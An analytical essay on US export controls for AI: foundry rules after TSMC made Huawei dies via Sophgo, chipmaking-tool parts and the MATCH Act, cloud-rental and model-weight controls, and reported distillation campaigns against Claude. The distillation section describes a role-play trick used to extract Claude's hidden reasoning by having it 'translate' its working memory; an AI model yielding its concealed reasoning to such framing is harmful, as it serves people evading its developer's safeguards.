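Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. A foundry knows who placed an order but may not know who will use the chips.

American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC. The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found that TSMC had made the die. Analysts had thought that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei.

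American officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom MEXC quotes, put the number at about 2.9 million and the total price at roughly $500 million, or about $170 a die. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) says that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion. American law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales, so this is consistent with Patel's $500 million.

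By Huawei's published speeds, each die does roughly a third as much arithmetic as an H100. On paper, two million of them would match about 650,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The real figure is lower because some dies fail in packaging and each working one still needs HBM. Even so, a hidden customer of one foundry may have obtained nearly as much computing power as all those smuggled chips provided.

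TSMC seems to have been deceived, but it had some reason to be suspicious. It had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban, and the chip Sophgo ordered closely resembled the 910. BIS had also warned foundries in 2023 to be wary of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But a foundry that delivers bare dies may never see the memory, because another company adds it later.

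### The presumption that a chip needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why warning signs had failed. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the warning level, could still exceed the performance limits, and customers could misstate how fast a chip was. A customer could also order a die just under the warning level and have a packaging company combine it with others. Contracts sometimes prevented a foundry from analysing the design file, and the file might not have shown whether the chip exceeded the limits.

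BIS therefore chose two things that are easier to check, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Since January 2025 foundries and packagers have had to presume that a logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip that needs a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that this brings in many chips that are not themselves controlled. The presumption falls away in any of these cases:

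- BIS has approved the company that designed the chip, or the company qualifies for a temporary status called "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved does the packaging and confirms the count.

ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, adds that the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A typical phone processor is well under the limit with about 20 billion, while an H100 exceeds it with 80 billion. A customer who ordered two 20-billion-transistor dies to join in one package would exceed the current limit, because it applies to the finished package.

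Requiring the foundry to have evidence before it ships is a considerable improvement on the knowledge standard, because investigators no longer have to prove what somebody at the foundry suspected. The method would not work for hobby engines or pumps, because their sellers are far more numerous and have no comparable measurement to make.

The exemption for authorized designers is weaker. It covers companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain other, mostly allied, countries, as long as neither they nor their ultimate parent is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also agree to give the foundry information, which it reports to BIS. They were supposed to apply for full approval by April 2026, but Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, and an applicant can keep the status for another 180 days. A shell company that concealed its Chinese owner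 could therefore still claim the exemption. A member of the House of Representatives has called on the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The November 2026 rule dealt with another weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and whether it applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. 이's South Korean press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) describes a sharp cut in the route through approved packagers, meant to stop Chinese firms from getting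 advanced chips through paper companies in third countries. It also predicts harm to Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, which used the route to handle foreign orders quickly.

TSMC and Samsung make most of the advanced chips that outside designers order, and only a handful of other foundries can work at 16/14 nanometres. But their civilian business is very large, so an order for an AI die arrives among orders for chips for phones, cars, network equipment and cryptocurrency miners. Sophgo had ties to Bitmain, which makes mining machines. The obvious substitute for a TSMC or Samsung die is one from SMIC, whose output depends on its chipmaking machines.

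### Parts inside chipmaking machines

A machine that etches circuits into silicon uses a plasma, an electrically charged gas. A radio-frequency generator supplies the power, a matching network makes sure the plasma absorbs it, and an electrostatic chuck holds the silicon wafer flat by electric charge. Lithography machines, which print the circuits, need lasers and very precise lenses. Chinese companies build both kinds of machine, though not yet as well as the leading foreign companies, and they can improve faster if they can buy good parts.

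The American control list covers advanced chipmaking machines and the components "specially designed" for them. As with missile parts, that phrase tends to leave out components that also have ordinary uses. BIS fills part of the gap by restricting sales to named buyers, and in December 2024 it added Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List. The extended foreign direct product rule also covers certain foreign-made machines that contain chips made with American technology. BIS acknowledged at the time that China was responding to the earlier controls, including those on key parts, by funding its own toolmakers and building up alternative suppliers.

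How Chinese toolmakers get foreign parts is poorly documented, but the rules allow some purchases. A toolmaker that BIS has not listed can buy general-purpose parts that are on no control list. Toolmakers can also buy from foreign companies whose products fall outside American jurisdiction. For example, the de minimis rule would exempt a $40,000 German power generator containing $4,000 of controlled American components, unless one of the special rules covered it. An unlisted trading company could also buy the generator and illegally pass it on to a listed toolmaker, which would be hard to detect.

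Two companies, the ASML subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, make nearly all the deep-ultraviolet lasers used in lithography, while more firms, in the United States, Europe and Japan, make radio-frequency generators. Manufacturers of solar panels, flat screens and coated glass also use these generators, and factories use industrial lasers to cut metal, so a buyer of either can plausibly claim a civilian purpose. Chinese substitutes exist for many of the simpler parts, though a less reliable generator can spoil wafers and slow a factory down.

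### What the MATCH Act would add

The MATCH Act, a bill to align technology controls with allies, would reach much further into this trade. Baumgartner (2026) offered a version for the House defence bill in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Within 90 days, officials would have to identify "key chokepoint" equipment and components, meaning those that China and the other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at comparable quality. They would have to consider electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, and certain optics, lasers, radio-frequency generators and matching networks. If they left any of these out, they would have to justify the decision to Congress.

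The bill also treats any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment as a restricted facility, whether or not BIS has put it on the Entity List. Officials would by default deny licences to export to it anything that American law covers or could be extended to cover. That includes a foreign product with any controlled American content, or with even one chip presumed to come from American technology. The German generator would need a licence on either ground, since CSIS thinks practically every chip in the world meets the second test.

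Servicing, including repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, would also need a licence. This could matter as much as the ban on parts, because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and a factory cannot stockpile the work of foreign engineers. Foreign-owned plants already operating in China would be exempt as long as they stayed foreign-owned, which would protect the Samsung and SK Hynix memory plants there.

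Allied governments would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' exports. The version introduced earlier in the year allowed 150 days, according to *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office. The longer deadline gives diplomats more time, but it also lets Chinese companies stockpile for longer, a risk the bill mentions. The whole measure would expire after five years.

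The MATCH Act has bipartisan support but has not become law. It reached the House on 2 April and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, lawmakers moved three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that American chip curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills.

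Even so, the MATCH Act may be delayed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to block it. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

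### The closest match to missile parts

Of the three, machine parts most resemble missile components. A radio-frequency generator, like an accelerometer or a small jet engine, has legitimate buyers in several industries. Companies in several countries make it, and customs officers cannot tell its destination by looking at it. Whether controls apply also often depends on whether a part is "specially designed" for a listed machine and on what the seller knows about the buyer. The MATCH Act would partly replace these tests with simpler ones based on the buyer's identity and whether the product contains any American technology. Officials would still have to find the trading companies that buy on a toolmaker's behalf.

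Some parts, such as lithography lasers and lenses, are exceptions because few companies can make them. A Chinese toolmaker that lacks one of these may be unable to finish its machine, even if it can buy all the ordinary parts.

Leaks of machine parts could also do more damage than leaks of missile parts. A smuggled gyroscope is used for one flight, but a smuggled generator can help an etching machine process wafers for years, and each wafer yields dozens of processors. However, the generator eventually wears out and the etching machine needs spares and adjustment, whereas a missile that already has its gyroscope needs nothing more from the supplier. A government that can stop replacements and servicing can therefore still reduce a factory's output after the generator has been smuggled in.

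## Renting computing power instead of importing chips

A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips into China can rent them abroad. It might send its data and instructions over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, then download the trained model. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this, however many chips the developer rented.

### Why the rules missed rentals

Export controls apply to goods, software and know-how that cross a border or pass to someone else abroad. A rented chip stays where it is and keeps the same owner. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS did not treat a company as exporting a program when it let foreigners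 run the program on its American server, as long as they could not download it or receive its code.

Those opinions suited controls meant to keep particular machines out of particular places, but they suit AI chips badly because a developer wants the model, which it can download from anywhere. The gap became harder to defend after October 2023, when BIS began requiring a licence for AI chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies in any country. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy a server with these chips without a licence, but it could rent an identical one from a local data centre.

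### What Chinese firms rented

An early case involved iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the company rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

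Figures for the whole trade are poor. The best figure for a single company is for Megaspeed, which bought 136,000 chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Another Singapore company, Aolani, planned to supply computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and bankers had agreed to lend about $500 million for the project, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. The loan would buy roughly 15,000 chips at the average price Megaspeed paid.

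Broader figures show how large the region's industry has become but not how much of it serves Chinese customers. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, but that figure includes some of its sales to Taiwan and China. TechSpot also reports that China's leading laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's chips for their flagship models, especially early in training. If so, rented chips have probably contributed to some of China's best models.

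### The data-centre control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not reverse its old opinions outright in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, but Wiley Rein thinks the rule narrows them. BIS restricts the chips that make a rental possible instead of treating the rental as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers needs a licence if they know the goods will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places, and if the company gets its access through an intermediary. BIS says it will judge applications case by case, so some rentals may continue with its approval.

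"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 scores 15,824 TPP, so up to 758 of them fit under the limit, as do about 333 of the newer B200s. The older control on supercomputers in China starts at about four times as many H100s. TPP also suits AI better than that control's measures because it fully counts 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

It is less clear whether each Chinese customer has its own allowance or all of a data centre's Chinese customers share one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests a shared allowance. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

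BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing its chips among buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

The control also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Thai company buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, finds too few customers and rents 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. The Thai company needs a licence for the rental even though no chip has moved. A later buyer of the data centre would also need a licence for such a rental, although it had no part in the original chip sale.

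Exporters also cannot rely on the de minimis rule when they know about a forbidden rental. Suppose a Japanese company builds a $100 million prefabricated data centre that contains $20 million of controlled American chips. The chips make up 20% of the value, below the usual 25% limit, so the de minimis rule might have exempted the sale. But at $25,000 each, $20 million buys 800 H100s, which exceeds the new threshold, so the company would need a licence if it knew that a Chinese firm was going to rent them all.

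BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows each visitor, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exception spares Chinese social media companies and online retailers much disruption. But the same chips can also train a language model, so somebody has to check that a customer who claims the exception is running a recommender system.

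Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but it can stop an operator from getting the next generation, which most operators need to stay competitive.

### The five countries

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud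 company in Malaysia can therefore expand without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs, although the data-centre control applies to both.

BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licensing requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the American export control system. The MTCR has no such penalties, though American missile sanctions can apply to governments as well as companies.

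Malaysia said its data centres must comply. Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government was also discussing the details with American officials. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes (2026), *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*).

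The new licences are a serious problem for countries that had hoped to do business with both the United States and China. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that American and Chinese companies had both pledged to invest billions of dollars in South-east Asia, partly because the region seemed neutral.

### Renting below the limit

A Chinese developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting chips in many small lots. Renting 100,000 H100s in lots of 758 would take 132 data centres. Each lot would draw only about half a megawatt, excluding cooling, so finding space would not be hard. Newer chips would not reduce the number of sites, because the threshold limits computing power, not the number of chips.

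A single site of this size is of little use for training a frontier model. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number needed to train a leading model in 2023 or early 2024.

Together, the sites could serve finished models to customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning without exchanging much data. Training one model across all of them would be harder but possible. Each site would have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough for its own copy of a very large model, so the developer could use the method behind Covenant-72B and have the sites exchange updates only occasionally. In the experiment that Epoch AI cites, splitting the work among eight participants wasted about a third of the computing. If that pattern held, 132 sites would do the work of about 39,000 H100s in one place. This rough extrapolation suggests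 that splitting the order would waste more than half of the computing power but still leave a large machine.

The legal obstacle may be greater than the technical one. Data centres that train a model together share work and copy data to one another, so BIS could argue that they are linked, which would put the developer over the limit as soon as two full sites joined the run. But the developer would be creating the link, and each site's owner might see only encrypted traffic to unfamiliar addresses. If the 132 sites had separate owners, each might truthfully say it did not know about the link, which a single owner of all the sites could hardly claim. No developer is known to have tried this, and finding that many data centres would take time and attract attention.

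### Objections to the rule

Industry's most urgent complaint is about timing. According to TechSpot, an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that the rule came with no guidance on how to apply for a licence, although the 90 days had already started. The rule took effect three days after BIS made it public, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the deadline for existing providers. A thirty-day grace period covers certain shipments already in transit.

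Nvidia's first response went further than the rule required. Dell and Supermicro, the server maker in the alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to the Financial Times' sources. The stoppage may be temporary while companies work out how to comply. It has already affected Aolani, whose bankers stopped issuing the credit they had promised, and ByteDance may drop the project. Lenders with $500 million at stake have their own reasons to check licences and ownership. Missile controls rarely had this help from lenders, because buyers did not need bank loans to order parts such as gyroscopes.

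The law firm Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using. Operators who had rented out chips in the past could point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that cloud computing was outside its rules.

Others are uneasy that BIS did not write the rule itself. BIS said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else. A few days earlier, the Treasury Secretary had criticised the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, for restricting exports to Megaspeed too late. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect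 access* (2026)). BIS will decide on licences under this political pressure, and a lenient policy could let large rentals continue legally.

BIS's main answer to critics is that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls, because a Chinese company already needed a licence to buy the chips. Many in Congress agree. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

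### American clouds and the bills in Congress

The rule does not cover the large group of chips in data centres in the United States. It applies to exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes its targets as overseas data centres. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia has not exported them, so a Chinese developer that rents those chips appears to be outside the new control. McGuire's complaint that DeepSeek could train on an American cloud may therefore still hold.

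The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over rented computing power. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm says BIS had spent 15 years trying to clarify how its rules applied to the cloud. The bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted by another firm, Baker McKenzie. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, supports the idea but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

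The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that such a law would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but says it would probably limit American innovation too. The strength of that objection depends on how many customers the law would affect. If American cloud companies had to check every foreign customer, they would have costs that foreign competitors might not, but a limit like the one in the November rule would not affect most customers.

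An earlier scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let foreign data centres in specified countries apply for trusted status and then receive chips more quickly. The government could examine an operator before any chips arrived, which is more reliable than expecting a server maker to notice something wrong. But the scheme only works if untrusted operators have no easier way to get chips.

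### Landlords and sellers of parts

In missile controls, the closest equivalent to restricting cloud access is the licence that Americans need before knowingly helping certain countries' missile programmes, even if they supply no parts. Such help can matter more than parts, as the work of at least 150 West European engineers on the Condor II missile showed.

Chip rentals are easier to police than an engineer's advice, because they produce invoices and usage records. An engineer who teaches a foreign colleague how to cast a rocket motor may leave no trace, and can't take back what the colleague has learned. Chip rentals, like satellite launches, let customers use technology they do not possess, but buying a launch does not give a customer a missile, whereas renting chips can give it a trained model.

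A data-centre operator is also better placed than a seller of parts to detect and stop misuse. A company that sells an actuator normally has no further contact with it. An operator keeps the chips and knows how many each customer is using, how long they are used and how much data is moving between them. It can close an account within minutes. Enforcement does not depend on a customs officer recognising a component, and a customer who deceives the operator has to keep up the deception for as long as the rental lasts.

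Cloud operators usually can't see what a customer is computing. They can tell large jobs from small ones, but a language model and a recommender system may both use thousands of chips for weeks, which makes the exception for recommenders hard to enforce. An operator that discovers during a run that its customer is training a forbidden model can stop it, but if the operator finds out after the run has ended, the customer may already have the weights.

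### Hidden ownership

These controls depend on knowing who the customer is. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This is easy when a subsidiary uses its parent's name, but a compliance department may be unable to identify the real owner of a Singapore start-up whose shares are held through a holding company in a friend's name.

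Officials and specialists also struggled with this. American investigators took about two years after opening the Megaspeed case to put the company on the Entity List, and C4ADS did not confirm Megaspeed's suspected Chinese ties.

Megaspeed itself rented out data-centre capacity, and a provider that wants to hide its customers is worse than no monitor, because officials may rely on what it tells them. Even an honest small provider may depend on one customer for most of its revenue and be reluctant to question it. A large American cloud company has many customers and more to lose from a violation, so it should find it easier to turn a customer away.

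Hiding ownership is also much cheaper than splitting an order among 132 sites, because registering a company in a third country costs very little. If the real owner stays hidden, the 12,000,000 TPP limit does not apply. The new licence requirement makes this harder in the five named countries, because officials can check a buyer's ownership before the chips leave. In Japan or much of Europe, a buyer that looks local needs no such licence, and the companies that sell the servers and rent out the chips are still mainly responsible for noticing a hidden Chinese parent.

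## Whether model weights can be controlled once they can be copied

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia does so to produce model weights it can download. The weights are much easier to move than the chips because they can cross a border in hours. From January 2025 to November 2026, the United States required a licence for the most advanced weights but never enforced the requirement. During that time, according to American agencies, Chinese companies copied some of the abilities of American models without obtaining their weights.

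### Missile know-how and the public domain

Missile controls cover information as well as hardware. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines "technology" as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It can be a document, such as a blueprint, an algorithm or a manual, or help from a person, such as training or consulting. Drawings of a cruise missile engine can therefore need a licence, and so can lessons on how to build one. Approval to export an engine also covers the minimum know-how needed to install, run and repair it, but not the know-how to make another.

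The exemption for technology in the public domain covers anything released with no restrictions, other than copyright, on passing it on. The exemption for software is narrower because a note limits it to general-purpose, mass-market programs. A missile-guidance program would not obviously qualify just because somebody had posted it online.

The public-domain exemption has probably done little to weaken missile controls. Engine makers treat their drawings as trade secrets, and governments classify many of them. Anyone who did find a set online would still need the right alloys, machine tools and test equipment. AI developers, however, often publish weights to attract users and outside programmers, and anyone with a suitable computer can run them. Applying the exemption to models therefore releases the finished product, not just a description of it.

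### Category 4E091

BIS created its control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave them their own entry on the control list, 4E091. BIS argued that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and that weights were riskier still because thieves could copy them and send them "anywhere in the world instantaneously".

The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to complete a training run of that size, and 100,000 would need about a month. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold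 at roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so BIS was mainly preparing for the next generation of models.

Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, and LexBlog reports that BIS intended to presume denial for every application. However, the rule would have let companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners store their own weights abroad without a licence, except in arms-embargoed countries.

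The control also covered weights made abroad, because BIS (2025) extended the foreign direct product rule to models trained on controlled chips, including versions later fine-tuned or compressed. A company in Abu Dhabi that had trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own data centre in Egypt, and BIS would probably have refused.

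BIS exempted published weights altogether. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed 10²⁶ operations. Controlling such a model would have been pointless, because anyone could already download one at least as good for free. But the exemption meant that the threshold for control would rise whenever anyone, possibly a Chinese company, published a better open model, much as officials had to keep raising the old limits on fast computers. If open models trailed the best closed ones by six months, the control would in effect have protected an American model's weights for about six months.

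*The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions left the control "largely symbolic". That seems too harsh, since the control still covered the newest closed models, which a rival would most like to have. The control was never tested, because companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025 at the earliest, and two days before that the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

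When BIS removed 4E091, its control on model weights, in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster points out. American goods and technology that appear on no control list are still subject to older rules on forbidden buyers and uses, which Siwen Cremean (2025) describes in a note for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. An American developer could therefore still need a licence to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List.

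### Stolen weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. An outside hacker could take it, and so could an employee or business partner with a legitimate copy.

The best-known leak happened in the last of these ways. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Later takedowns could not remove every copy. Insiders have also taken valuable AI files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies, although the files concerned chips and data centres, not a model.

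A licence requirement does not deter spies, who are already breaking the law, but it can make the owners of weights protect them better. This was the more practical part of the 2025 rule. Companies storing controlled weights in the riskier countries would have had to keep them on machines that held no other organisation's data. They would also have had to vet staff, exclude people who had worked for the government or armed forces of an arms-embargoed country, and get an outside assessor to certify their security every year.

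They would also have had to limit how fast data could leave. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, it could be used only for narrow purposes, such as answering customers' questions. For the one-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, a rate that a few hundred customers receiving text at the same time would exceed. Limits of this kind suit weights well because the file is much larger than the answers the model gives. A thief who could copy the weights only as fast as the model sends text would need months, and somebody may notice in that time.

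These conditions had two large gaps. They applied to exports, so they did little to protect the copies on a developer's own servers in California. They also did not cover deliberate publication, so an American company required to guard its weights in an Indian data centre could still have lawfully posted the same file on a public website.

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. A company that wants to distil a rival's model writes many questions about the skills it wants to copy, or has a program write them. It sends the questions through customer accounts, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Answers that show the reasoning are more useful than bare results because the new model can learn the steps.

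Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published three sets of figures in 2026 on what it says Chinese companies did. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gave the first in February. The second was in a letter to US senators, which *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) summarises the third, from September.

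| Reported | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | More than 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen laboratory | Nearly 29 million, April to June | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Five campaigns | Nearly 200 million, of which Alibaba 151 million, May to July | Not given |

The June and September figures overlap, so they should not be added together. The accounts in the June letter averaged about 1,160 exchanges each, or somewhere between fifteen and thirty a day over the period, which a busy programmer could easily match. Some accounts were surely much more active than others, but the average suggests that counting messages would not be enough to find the accounts.

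If each answer averaged about 1,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges would have produced roughly 150 billion tokens, about a seventh of the text used to train Covenant-72B. That is too little to train a frontier model from scratch but a lot for improving an existing one, particularly if much of it is worked solutions to hard problems.

The campaigns also tried to extract Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows customers only in summary. Сизов reports that in one case someone told Claude it was an expert translator and asked it to put its earlier "working memory" into Japanese.

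### The evidence and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the American government backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms took billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data.

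According to the agencies, the firms bought access directly, from cloud companies, and from resellers that strip out information about the user. They also used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers. When a model's developer blocked one route, the firms' software switched to another. Some firms had systems to check whether the answers had been deliberately degraded.

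The agencies' account has weak points. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models by copying from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after R1. They may be counting later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes a small model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The main accusation could still be true, but these problems suggest that the agencies assembled the details hastily.

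EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures also don't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require knowing how the models would have performed without the copied answers, which only the firms could test. Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and it has a commercial reason to want its Chinese competitors restricted. I still expect the counts to be roughly right, because a company can see its own traffic, but it is harder to determine who was behind the accounts.

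In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that the Americans are trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too. But the dispute is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which his argument does not address. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang published their report.

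### Controls on a model's answers

The 2025 rule would not have stopped any of this, since BIS deliberately placed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. It wanted foreigners to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places. This was consistent with its earlier advice on cloud computing.

In June 2026 the American government briefly required a licence for foreign access to one AI model, which was the closest thing to a control on models' answers. Cutting off foreign users would hamper distillation but give up the foreign market, and a determined copier could still use an American intermediary.

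The agencies have so far relied on the developers, advising them to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to share what they find with cloud companies and resellers. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make the data less useful. This last measure worries me most, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

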